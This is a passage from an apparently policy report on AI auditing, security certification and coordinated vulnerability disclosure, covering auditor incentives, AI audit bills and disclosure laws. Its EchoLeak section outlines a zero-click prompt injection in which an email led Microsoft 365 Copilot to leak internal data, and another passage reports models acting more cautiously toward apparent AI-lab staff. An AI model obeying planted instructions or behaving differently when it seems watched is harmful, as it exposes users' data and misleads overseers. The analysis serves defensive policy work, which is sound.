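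The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers limited the influence of the top 1%, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, including those plants' earlier violations.

Every plant in the new system received the whole package, so the researchers cannot tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they did not randomise its timing. They expect the parts to work best together because, for example, a dishonest auditor who was paid more but not back-checked could keep the extra money. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the effects could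 fade if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

### What carries over to AI audits

The main lesson for AI is that auditors' terms of employment can matter more than the choice of auditor, since the same audit firms behaved differently under different terms. Gujarat's failed system had several of the safeguards that lawmakers now propose for AI, including certification, limits on repeat business and the threat of removal. California's register could fail in the same way if clients still choose and pay their auditors.

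Illinois would need few new administrative arrangements to pay for audits centrally. Levi and colleagues note that the state agency may already charge large developers a shared fee to cover the cost of administering the law. Legislators could extend this fee to pay for the audits and let the agency choose the auditors. The state should also watch prices, because auditors who charged far less than $300,000, which Brundage and colleagues give as the low end for a basic audit, would probably be skipping work.

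Back-checks are harder to carry over to AI audits. Two laboratories testing the same wastewater should get similar results, but two good security teams may find different flaws in the same model, so a new jailbreak found by a second team does not show that the first was dishonest or even careless. A regulator can still rerun the attacks in the auditor's log. This would expose invented results but not reveal attacks the auditor chose not to try.

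Another method would test the auditor directly. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly alters what is being inspected to see whether the inspector reports the change. For an AI audit, the regulator could have a backdoor planted in a test copy of the model. An auditor who did not report it might be incompetent rather than corrupt, but the regulator would want to know either way.

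Surprise is also hard to achieve when a model's behaviour depends on who seems to be using it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research by the nonprofit Transluce that found this pattern. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI labs. Back-checkers should therefore test through ordinary customer accounts as well as special access.

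The AI industry also has far fewer companies to audit. If a Gujarat auditor had falsified one reading at each of 15 plants, and each reading had a 20% chance of a back-check, there would have been about a 96% chance that at least one false reading was checked. An AI auditor with one client and one report would face only a 20% chance. Regulators should therefore recheck part of every AI audit, which is affordable because there would be so few audits.

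Random assignment also achieves little if only two or three firms can do the work. An auditor may need months to learn a developer's systems, so assigning a new one every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors must first learn a client's business. This gives an auditor more time to become friendly with the company, but the company still need not control the auditor's pay.

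### Does security certification reduce breaches?

An honest audit could still check the wrong things. To find out whether certification makes organisations safer, researchers need to compare certified organisations with others that are otherwise alike. Little of the best-known evidence comes from such comparisons, and none comes from a randomised trial.

| Evidence | Design | Can it support a causal claim? |
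|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | Compares insurance claims from organisations with and without the scheme's controls | No, because organisations choose whether to join |
| PCI DSS | Investigates companies after breaches | No, because it leaves out companies that escaped a breach |
| US hospitals | Compares similar hospitals before and after they declared that they met a standard | Partly, because other differences between them could remain |
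| TRUSTe | Compares certified websites with others | No, but it shows who seeks a certificate |
| Common Criteria | Studies failures in evaluated products | No, but it shows how an evaluation can fail |
| DigiNotar | Reconstructs one breach | No, for the same reason |

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that covers five basic protections, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. For the standard certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an outside body reviews the answers. A higher level adds technical tests. The government reports that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims.

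This figure may overstate the effect of certification, because careful organisations are more likely to seek it. Suppose that careful companies make one claim a year per 100 companies, and careless ones make 15. If every certified company is careful and 80% of the uncertified ones are careless, the uncertified group makes 12.2 claims a year per 100 companies. The certified group then makes about 92% fewer claims per company, even if the certificate has no effect.

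A 15-fold difference between careful and careless companies is large, so selection may not explain all of it. There is also direct evidence that the protections work. In a 2015 study, Lancaster University researchers examined about 200 known vulnerabilities and found that the scheme's controls would fully or partly block attacks on nearly all of them. But they assumed that an organisation had put the controls in place, which a questionnaire cannot guarantee. The government could learn much more by offering free certification through a lottery and comparing later breaches among winners and losers.

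Companies that handle payment cards must meet PCI DSS, a security standard set by the card industry. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within about three months attackers had stolen data from 40 million cards. Supporters of the standard say companies often let their protections lapse after the assessor leaves. Verizon wrote in its *2015 PCI Compliance Report* that none of the breached companies it had investigated over ten years was fully compliant at the time of the breach.

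That finding does not show that compliance prevents breaches. In the same report, under 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. At that rate, about seven in ten breached companies would have been out of compliance even if the standard had no effect. Investigators are also more likely to find lapses after a breach, because they search harder and know which protection failed. The report is more useful for AI as evidence that a passed assessment can go out of date within months.

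Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, used a stronger design. They studied a US programme in which hospitals declared that they met federal standards for electronic records, including a review of security risks. They matched these hospitals with similar ones and compared how both groups changed over time. Hospitals that made the declaration had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the next year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. The matching reduces the selection problem, although hospitals already planning to improve their security may have been quicker to join.

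Certification can also attract less trustworthy applicants. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with websites that did not. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Dubious sites had the most to gain from appearing honest, and TRUSTe did not check applicants carefully enough to keep them out. The seal itself probably did not make the sites worse. An AI certificate that is easy to get could attract the same kind of applicant.

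The closest precedent for the FRONTIER Act's licensed bodies is Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. Governments approve the laboratories, but the manufacturer chooses and pays one of them, and often writes the list of security claims it will test. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson draw on their research into bank card systems in *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012). In 2008, Cambridge researchers had shown that criminals could use simple tools to record card details and PINs inside two common payment terminals that had passed security evaluations. The evaluation reports were secret, so outsiders could not see what the evaluators had missed. Case studies like this show that government approval of a laboratory does not remove the manufacturer's influence over it, though they cannot establish how often evaluations fail.

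DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine, had passed outside audits against a European standard. In 2011 an intruder broke in and created at least 531 false certificates, and someone used one of them to spy on Google users, most of them in Iran. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found outdated software on public web servers, no antivirus protection on the servers it examined and a weak administrator password. A basic technical test should have found some of these faults, so the audits had not ensured basic security. We cannot tell from one breach how many others the same audits prevented.

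Overall, the evidence suggests that basic protections work, but that a certificate is an unreliable sign that an organisation has them and will keep them. AI certificates would have a further weakness, because nobody has equally dependable protections against jailbreaks or prompt injection. UK AISI considers the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify that an AI system is safe, although it thinks the evaluations encourage developers to do better.

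### Too few auditors, and too close to the companies

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessment of frontier models as a young field with few organisations. CAISI's budget is small, so the government is not well placed to fill the gap.

The shortage of auditors is worse than the number of auditing organisations suggests. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. He also said that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million files can be as useless as none. An audit like this takes up experts' time at both the auditor and the developer.

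Technology trade groups cited the shortage in opposing the Illinois law. They argued that it was premature to require audits without certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this argument weak because the audits do not begin until 2028 and the requirement will encourage people to enter the field.

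The Center is probably right that few auditors will train for work that nobody has to buy. But a deadline can produce bad audits if demand grows faster than skill, and many firms in Gujarat were willing to sign a report below cost. The FRONTIER Act handles this risk sensibly for the largest developers. They would have to retain a licensed body starting a year after the government first licensed one with room for a client, and a congressional watchdog would report every year on whether the market had enough capacity and independence. But the requirement would never take effect if no applicant qualified for a license.

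The few people qualified to audit AI systems often have ties to the companies that build them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), a September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology warns about capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. The paper, which Bogen co-wrote, also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that shield established companies from competition. It adds that industry proposals focus mainly on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

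Auditors can lose their independence without being bribed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Chiodo objected that such evaluators would get a desk, join the staff for Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who had become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan a recipe for "cultural capture".

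Both critics also distrust Anthropic's wish to redact sensitive information from the published findings. Amodei promised not to redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but only someone with the full text, such as a regulator, could check that promise. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department the unredacted report on request and let officials challenge redactions that seemed too broad.

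Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, defends private auditors by arguing that licensed bodies can update their methods as models change, whereas detailed technical rules in a statute would go out of date. Fathom makes a similar argument and adds that competition would push verifiers to improve. Competition would help if the government or the public chose the verifier, but when developers choose, it may reward the one that causes them the least trouble.

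Fortune (2026) published an argument that independent verification would also make insurance possible, because insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. Insurance could improve auditors' incentives, especially if insurers chose the auditors, because an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster wants an accurate report. Insurers would still struggle to set prices because they have almost no record of past AI catastrophes.

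CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that in September OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement, its first support for a federal law requiring outside assessment. This endorsement doesn't show whether required audits work, since a company might want credible audits to reassure customers, or might simply expect to pass them easily. The argument that regulation shields large companies from smaller competitors is weaker against this bill, which exempts small developers from audits. It applies more strongly to auditors, because the first to be licensed could help shape the standards that later applicants must meet.

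### When an auditor can't require a fix

Bogen also argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. The evidence from the Gujarat plants suggests the same, since accurate reports reduced pollution mainly at plants that could expect severe penalties and had little effect at those whose violations the regulator usually tolerated.

In Illinois, the attorney general can presumably use the audit report to seek a fine if a developer has broken its own framework. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that some frameworks contain promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer cannot break. The developer doesn't have to accept an auditor's recommendation for a stronger rule.

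Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have 14 days after receiving a report to tell the verifier how it was responding to the recommended fixes. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate, and the government would receive that opinion with the developer's own report. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking these reporting rules. It doesn't clearly require the developer to make every recommended fix, although the Commerce Department could make some of them mandatory by regulation.

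The government would have much more power in an emergency. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days at a time. A developer that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $10 million a day.

Most security flaws would fall well short of that threshold. A flaw that let any outsider make an email assistant forward a company's contracts would be serious for the assistant's customers, but a single incident would be unlikely to injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An auditor might not even look for such a flaw, because the bill's assessments concern only catastrophic risk.

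A public authority is better placed than an auditor to decide whether to block a release. Letting auditors block releases would make their findings hard to ignore, but it would also let a private firm impose huge losses on its own client, and give the client a much stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor. The auditor could instead send serious findings to the authority and the developer at the same time. The authority would then have to order a fix or explain within a fixed period why it had not.

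Other companies can sometimes act sooner. After the DigiNotar breach became public, the main browser makers stopped trusting the company's certificates, and it was bankrupt within weeks. Large customers, insurers and cloud providers could put similar pressure on an AI developer by refusing to use, insure or host a model with a serious unfixed flaw. They would need to see the auditor's findings, or at least a summary that the developer had not written alone.

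## How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works in software

Unlike an auditor, an outsider who finds a flaw usually has no contract. The company hasn't agreed to read her report and might threaten to sue. Software companies and researchers developed coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) to handle this situation. The finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and together they agree on when to publish the details. Besides the finder and the vendor, which makes the software, CERT/CC describes deployers, who run the software, and coordinators, who help the others communicate.

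### One vulnerability from discovery to repair

Suppose a small company sells a document server, a program that other companies install on their own machines so staff can share files. A researcher notices that each download link contains the file's location. She can edit the link to make the server send her any file on the machine, including payroll records, without logging in.

| Step | Who acts | What they do | If someone does not answer |
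|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researcher | Tests the flaw on her own copy, using a harmless file | Does not arise, since only she knows |
| Private report | Researcher | Sends the vendor the affected version and the steps to repeat the attack | She tries other contacts, then a coordinator |
| Acknowledgement | Vendor | Confirms receipt and names a contact | She sets a publication date and tells the vendor |
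| Reproduction | Vendor's engineers | Repeat the attack on a clean copy | A coordinator can check the report |
| Severity score | Vendor | Rates how bad the flaw is | The researcher or a public database can publish a score |
| Repair | Vendor's engineers | Make the server reject locations outside the shared folder | She publishes at the deadline, with advice on reducing the risk |
| CVE entry | A body authorised to issue identifiers | Assigns a number, which stays private until publication | She asks another authorised body |
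| Publication | Vendor and researcher | Release the fix and a description of the flaw | Either can publish alone |
| Installation | Deployers | Install the fix | Their servers stay vulnerable |

The order of the steps can vary. CERT/CC notes that steps may be repeated within a single case, for example when each company that receives a report has to check it independently.

Vendors usually rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which many organisations still use, the base score for this kind of flaw is the sum of two numbers, rounded up to one decimal place. The first measures the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The second measures how easily an attacker can reach and use the flaw. The document server loses all confidentiality but nothing else, and the attacker needs neither an account nor a victim's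 help:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)(1 − 0)] ≈ 3.60
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The total is about 7.49, which rounds up to a score of 7.5, rated "high". If the attacker needed an ordinary user account, one factor of 0.85 would fall to 0.62 and the score to 6.5. If the attacker needed no account and could also change files and shut the server down, the score would be 9.8.

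The base score leaves out whether attackers are using the flaw and whether a particular customer's server is reachable from the internet. A deployer with hundreds of fixes waiting needs to know both. In June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to prioritize fixes by four criteria. According to CyberScoop, these are whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, whether the attack gives them control of the system and whether they are already using it. Agencies have three days to fix a vulnerability that meets all four. The document server's flaw might not meet the third criterion because it only lets attackers read files, although one of those files could contain an administrator's password.

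A customer's scanning software can look for the flaw's CVE number and report which machines still need the fix. Large vendors can often issue these numbers for their own products, and CERT/CC or MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE catalogue, can issue them for small vendors.

Releasing a fix also helps attackers. They can compare the new version of the program with the old one, find the lines that changed and work out what was wrong, even if the vendor has published no details. Customers therefore need to install the fix before someone builds an attack.

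### Standards and safe harbour

Two international standards describe the vendor's side of this process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors deal with outsiders, such as by receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers vendors' internal work, from investigating a report to releasing a fix. CERT/CC adapted its six phases from ISO/IEC 30111. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. CERT/CC's guide, also voluntary, gives more advice to finders and coordinators, who have to deal with vendors that follow neither standard.

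None of these documents protects the researcher from the law. Hacking laws in many countries depend on whether the owner authorised the access, and a company embarrassed by a report can claim that it did not. In a safe harbour, the company gives permission in advance, typically to researchers who test only the listed systems, avoid disrupting them, take no more data than they need to prove the flaw and report promptly.

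The promise binds only the organisation that makes it. The document server's vendor can permit attacks on its own test server, but it can't permit anyone to break into a customer's server or stop a prosecutor from bringing a case. The US Justice Department has reduced the risk of prosecution since 2022 with a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no specific defence for such research, though *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the law of security research, reported in February that one was being developed.

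### How long to keep a flaw secret

Some researchers prefer full disclosure, which means publishing all the details of a flaw without waiting for the vendor. They argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, and that users who learn of it can at least switch the software off. Publicity also embarrasses vendors that would otherwise ignore the problem. With the document server, however, immediate publication would give criminals a working method of attack before customers had a fix, and many customers would hear about the flaw after the criminals did.

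The argument for secrecy is that attackers can't exploit a flaw they don't know about. It is strongest when the flaw is hard to find and nobody can repair it soon. But secrecy doesn't stop someone else from finding the same flaw, and a vendor that doesn't expect the flaw to be published can postpone the repair indefinitely.

CVD keeps the secrecy but limits how long it lasts. The deadline has to be credible, so much depends on finders who are willing to publish when a vendor misses it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products, has the best-known deadline. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* works as follows, counting from the day the team reports the flaw:

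| What the vendor does | Ordinary flaw | Flaw that attackers are already using |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a fix by the deadline | Deadline is day 90; details appear 30 days after the fix | Deadline is day 7; details appear 30 days after the fix |
| Releases a fix in an agreed grace period | Fix by day 104; details on day 120 | Fix by day 10; details on day 37 |
| Releases no fix in time | Details on day 90 | Details on day 7 |

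If the document server's vendor released its fix on day 47, Project Zero would publish the details on day 77. A fix on day 90 would still give customers 30 days to install it. If the vendor missed the deadline without a grace period, Project Zero would publish the details before customers had a fix, which gives the vendor a strong reason to finish on time.

Google has changed the policy several times. *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (MacRumors, 2015) reports that it added the 14-day grace period after a controversy over its publication of flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time. From January 2020, Security Magazine reported, the team waited the full 90 days before publishing by default, even when the vendor fixed the flaw early. This gave vendors a reason to work quickly, since customers had 70 days to install a fix released on day 20 but only one day if it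 came on day 89. The current policy dates from April 2021. *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model* (Paganini, 2021) explains that the extra 30 days were meant to give users time to install fixes before attackers had the technical details.

When it announced the 2020 policy, Google said that vendors fixed the vulnerabilities in 97.7% of its reports within 90 days. The figure suggests that the deadline is realistic, but it has no comparison group. Vendors may also respond faster to Google than to an unknown researcher.

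The latest change addresses what Tim Willis (2025) of Project Zero calls the "upstream patch gap", when one company has a fix ready but the companies that use its code in their products have not yet passed it on. For example, a chip maker might fix its graphics software months before a phone maker sends the fix to customers. Since July 29, 2025, Project Zero has therefore announced each report within a week of making it. The announcement lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details.

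Google introduced this as a trial, which was still running in November 2026. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page then listed several flaws reported to Apple on October 30, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. The security writer Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about the change (Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). Attackers learn little from the news that Apple's image software has a flaw, since they could already assume so. The same announcement about a small, obscure program would be riskier because it could tell them where to look.

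### When many vendors share a flaw

The document server's vendor might discover that the faulty code came from a free library that 40 other products also use. The researcher can't easily find and contact 40 companies, and if one of them publishes its fix early, attackers can use it to work out how to attack the products that haven't been fixed. A coordinator such as CERT/CC finds the affected vendors, passes the report to them securely and tries to get them to agree on one publication date.

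The coordinator usually can't force anyone to cooperate, so it also needs a deadline. CERT/CC's default is to publish 45 days after it first contacts a vendor, whether or not a fix exists, although it can adjust the date. Waiting for the slowest of 40 vendors would be unfair to customers of the vendors that finished early, and would give more people time to leak the vulnerability.

Long embargoes with many participants can break. Google researchers and others told chip makers about the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre in 2017, and the companies planned to publish on January 9, 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the public code of the Linux operating system, reporters pieced the story together, and the companies published early, on January 3. Some customers had to wait for fixes that their suppliers had scheduled for the following week.

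### Disclosure programmes, bug bounties and penetration tests

A vulnerability disclosure programme does not have to pay people for reporting flaws. Someone who found the document server's flaw by accident could report it through the programme as easily as a professional could.

Bug bounty payments attract more people to look for flaws, but they also attract duplicate and worthless reports, which staff have to sort from the useful ones. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says that people have treated a bounty as a sign that a vendor handles vulnerabilities maturely. HackerOne sells bounty services, so it has an interest in that view. If a company opens a bounty before it has enough engineers to fix what people find, it will mostly get a longer list of unfixed flaws.

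In a penetration test, an organisation hires specific people to attack agreed targets during a set period. It pays for their time even if they find nothing, and it normally controls the report. Like an audit, a penetration test can cover internal systems that would be unwise to open to the public.

### Where the law requires disclosure

Most disclosure of software flaws is voluntary. The main legal duties differ in whom they bind, and none was written mainly for AI.

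| Rule | Main duty | AI model on its own | AI service on a website | Product that contains AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Unclear; probably not if the weights are free | Usually not | Yes |
| US directive BOD 20-01 | Federal civilian agencies publish a disclosure policy | No | Yes, if it is part of an agency's own online systems | Only as part of such a system |
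| UK connected-product rules | Makers of consumer devices publish a contact for reports | No | Not by itself | Yes, if it is a covered device |
| China's 2021 rule | Makers of network products report vulnerabilities to the state within 48 hours | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if it is a network product |

#### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), covers "products with digital elements", such as installed software and connected devices. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products once they know that attackers are exploiting them, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out three stages:

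- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware
- a full notification within 72 hours of becoming aware
- a final report, due within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident

If the document server's vendor learned at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals were stealing payroll files, it would have to send the warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The final report would be due 14 days after the vendor had a fix or another corrective measure, so the reporting deadlines don't force it to repair the flaw by any particular date.

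The researcher's original report would not trigger these deadlines, because nobody had yet used the flaw in an attack. The broader duty to handle vulnerabilities applies from December 11, 2027, when manufacturers must also have a CVD policy. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that manufacturers must normally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the duty to report exploitation continues after support ends.

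Manufacturers file each report once, through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The platform launched in September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The report goes to ENISA and to a national response team, which passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. The national team can delay passing it on for security reasons, including when the parties to a CVD case have not yet agreed to disclosure. The option to delay matters because a database of unfixed vulnerabilities would be a valuable target for spies.

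The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do. If it doesn't do so in time, the national team can. Anyone may voluntarily report a vulnerability to the team, so a researcher whose emails to the manufacturer go unanswered has an official body to turn to. When an outsider reports a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, the team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. Reporting does not by itself increase anyone's liability, but failing to comply can cost a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm CMS.

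Whether the CRA covers an AI system depends largely on how people access it, so the same model could be covered in an app but not on a website. Under the Commission's non-binding guidance, the Act covers software that users install, but not a web application that people reach only through a browser, unless that application supports a covered product. A chatbot on a website therefore normally falls outside the Act. If the same company also offers a phone app that can't work without its servers, the Act covers the app and probably the model on those servers, as part of the "remote data processing" that the app needs.

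A company that builds someone else's model into its own product is the manufacturer of that product, and CMS considers this true whether the company downloads the model or calls it over the internet. CMS also argues that prompt injection usually arises from how a company connects a model to emails or documents, not from the model itself. On that reading, the maker of an installed email assistant would have to report an exploited prompt injection even if another company had trained the model.

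It is less certain whether the CRA covers a model on its own. The CRA defines software as computer code, which describes a program better than a file of weights. Even if weights qualify as software, someone who simply gives them away probably has no manufacturer's duties, because free and open-source software that nobody monetises is not "placed on the market", as Orrick explains. The Commission has said that it may issue guidance on how the CRA and the AI Act interact. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but this duty does not cover a dangerous flaw that has not yet caused one.

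#### The United States, Britain and China

CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) requires each US federal civilian agency to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy for its internet-accessible systems and maintain a process for handling reports. In the policy, the agency must commit not to pursue legal action over research it considers a good-faith effort to follow the policy. The directive would cover a public chatbot that an agency ran on its own systems, but it doesn't authorize researchers to test the systems of the company that supplied the model, and it requires nothing of that company.

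Britain's rules come from the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and have applied since April 29, 2024. Makers of consumer devices that connect to a network must publish a contact for security reports, say when a reporter can expect an acknowledgement and progress updates, and state how long they will provide security updates. The law covers a smart speaker with an AI assistant but not a chatbot on a website, and it exempts some devices, including laptops. It has no equivalent of the EU's 24-hour warning to the authorities.

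China's rule, in force since September 2021, goes further than the EU's because it also covers vulnerabilities that no one has exploited. A company that makes a network product, whether hardware or software, must report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rule also restricts publication before a fix is available and bars people from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Installed AI software fits the description of a network product fairly easily, but the rule does not mention AI models, and it is unclear whether it applies to a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

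Early reporting could help the Chinese government protect important systems. It also gives the state unfixed vulnerabilities, which critics fear its hackers could use. The EU reduces this risk by asking only for vulnerabilities that attackers have already found, though its national teams could in principle misuse those too.

A Chinese company can be penalized even when it follows normal coordinated vulnerability disclosure practice. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a free software library used worldwide, to the foundation that maintains it. The following month, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government as well.

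## How disclosure changes when the flaw is in an AI model

The flaw in the imaginary document server can be exploited every time, belongs to a numbered version of the program, and disappears when an engineer changes a few lines of code. Coordinated disclosure depends on all three properties. A flaw in an AI model may have none of them, so parts of the process work badly for AI models, and researchers have proposed replacements.

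### Where the software process breaks down

A model flaw may appear only some of the time, so the vendor's engineers may fail to reproduce the attack and close a valid report as mistaken.

Developers checking a reported flaw may be testing a different system from the one the researcher used. Longpre and colleagues, who designed the reporting system FLARE-AI, give the example of Claude. It comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that they need the model, version, access route and location to fix a flaw, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

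Severity scores don't include a field for how often an attack succeeds. The closest factor in CVSS is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. Rating it high would lower the document server's score from 7.5 to 5.9, whether the attack worked half the time or once in a thousand attempts. A published score also stays accurate only if the defect doesn't change, but any update to a model can make an attack more or less reliable.

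It is hard to say when a flaw in an AI model is fixed, because a reworded attack may still work after the model is retrained or a filter is added. This complicates disclosure deadlines like Project Zero's, which depend on the date of the fix. A hosted model may also have no public version number to cite in a CVE entry.

It is also harder to justify publishing some model flaws, such as jailbreaks, before they are fixed. When a researcher publishes a flaw in a document server, customers can switch the server off. A company that learns of a prompt injection can disconnect its assistant from email. But the victims of a jailbreak are often not customers. Someone targeted by a fraudster using a jailbroken model can't switch that model off, and the same jailbreak may work on competing models. The researcher could publish the success rate and withhold the prompt, but then other people couldn't check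 her claim.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails, documents and chats. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reported that an outsider could make Copilot expose internal data by sending an employee an email, even if the employee clicked on nothing. The security company Aim Security found the flaw after studying Copilot for about three months.

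The dates below come from Goldman, Information Security Buzz and the public record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim finds the flaw and reports it privately to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft attempts a fix and, on April 9, reserves a CVE number |
| May | Microsoft finds further problems related to the flaw and completes the repair on its servers |
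| June 11 | Microsoft and Aim publish |
| June 14 | CISA records no known exploitation |

Much of this followed the ordinary software process. Microsoft had a team ready to receive the report, and Aim kept the flaw secret until it was fixed. Customers did not have to install anything. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft's advisory and Aim's findings appeared on the same day.

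Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. That is plausible, but the company had an interest in reassuring them and was best placed to search its own logs. CISA's entry means only that the agency knew of no attack. Victims might not have noticed an attack, since it also concealed where the instructions came from, according to Goldman.

Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that the five months the repair took was on the "(very) high side" and that Microsoft had needed time to find the right teams and explain the new problem to them. A 90-day deadline would have expired between April 1 and May 1, depending on the day of the report, so Aim would probably have had to publish before Microsoft finished the repair. Waiting protected Copilot's customers from copycats but left them exposed for longer to anyone who had found the flaw independently.

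The standard labels also fitted badly. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, the same as the document server flaw. They disagreed on whether the damage reaches beyond the flawed component, which would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and whether the attacker can also alter some data, which would raise it further to 9.3. With an assistant, the first decision depends on whether an employee's mailbox counts as part of Copilot or as a separate system.

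The listed weakness type also changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish copy of the earlier record, lists command injection, but the current record uses a broader category for injection of any kind. The weakness catalogue has an entry for prompt injection. However, indirect prompt injection, the type used in EchoLeak, may need a different entry, according to guidance reproduced by CIRCL, a Luxembourg security centre.

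The record has a dash instead of a version number and marks Copilot as an "exclusively hosted service". Automated tools can easily misread such an entry. In November 2026, GCVE's page still showed a forecast of about a 7% chance that EchoLeak would be exploited, higher than for roughly 94% of vulnerabilities. The forecasting method makes sense for software that some customers haven't patched, but Microsoft had fixed its servers 18 months earlier.

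Microsoft's repair blocked the EchoLeak attack but didn't remove the underlying weakness to prompt injection. IPA, a Japanese government technology agency, considers this weakness a problem of generative AI in general and knows of no way to make a model strictly separate confidential material from the rest. It advises organisations to keep AI systems that handle sensitive information apart from those that don't. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59272* records a later command-injection flaw, also scored 9.3, that exposed information through Copilot. That flaw may have worked quite differently, so it doesn't prove that the EchoLeak repair failed.

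Other companies' assistants may have had the same weakness. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim hoped that publication would make other vendors "wake up", which suggests that those vendors learned of the flaw at the same time as potential attackers. If the flaw had been in a shared software library, a coordinator could have looked for products that contained the library, but assistants with a similar design may share no code.

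### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

A developer can reject a report by saying the model is working as intended, and an outsider may be unable to prove otherwise. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (CFD), a framework Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024, is mainly a way to settle such disputes.

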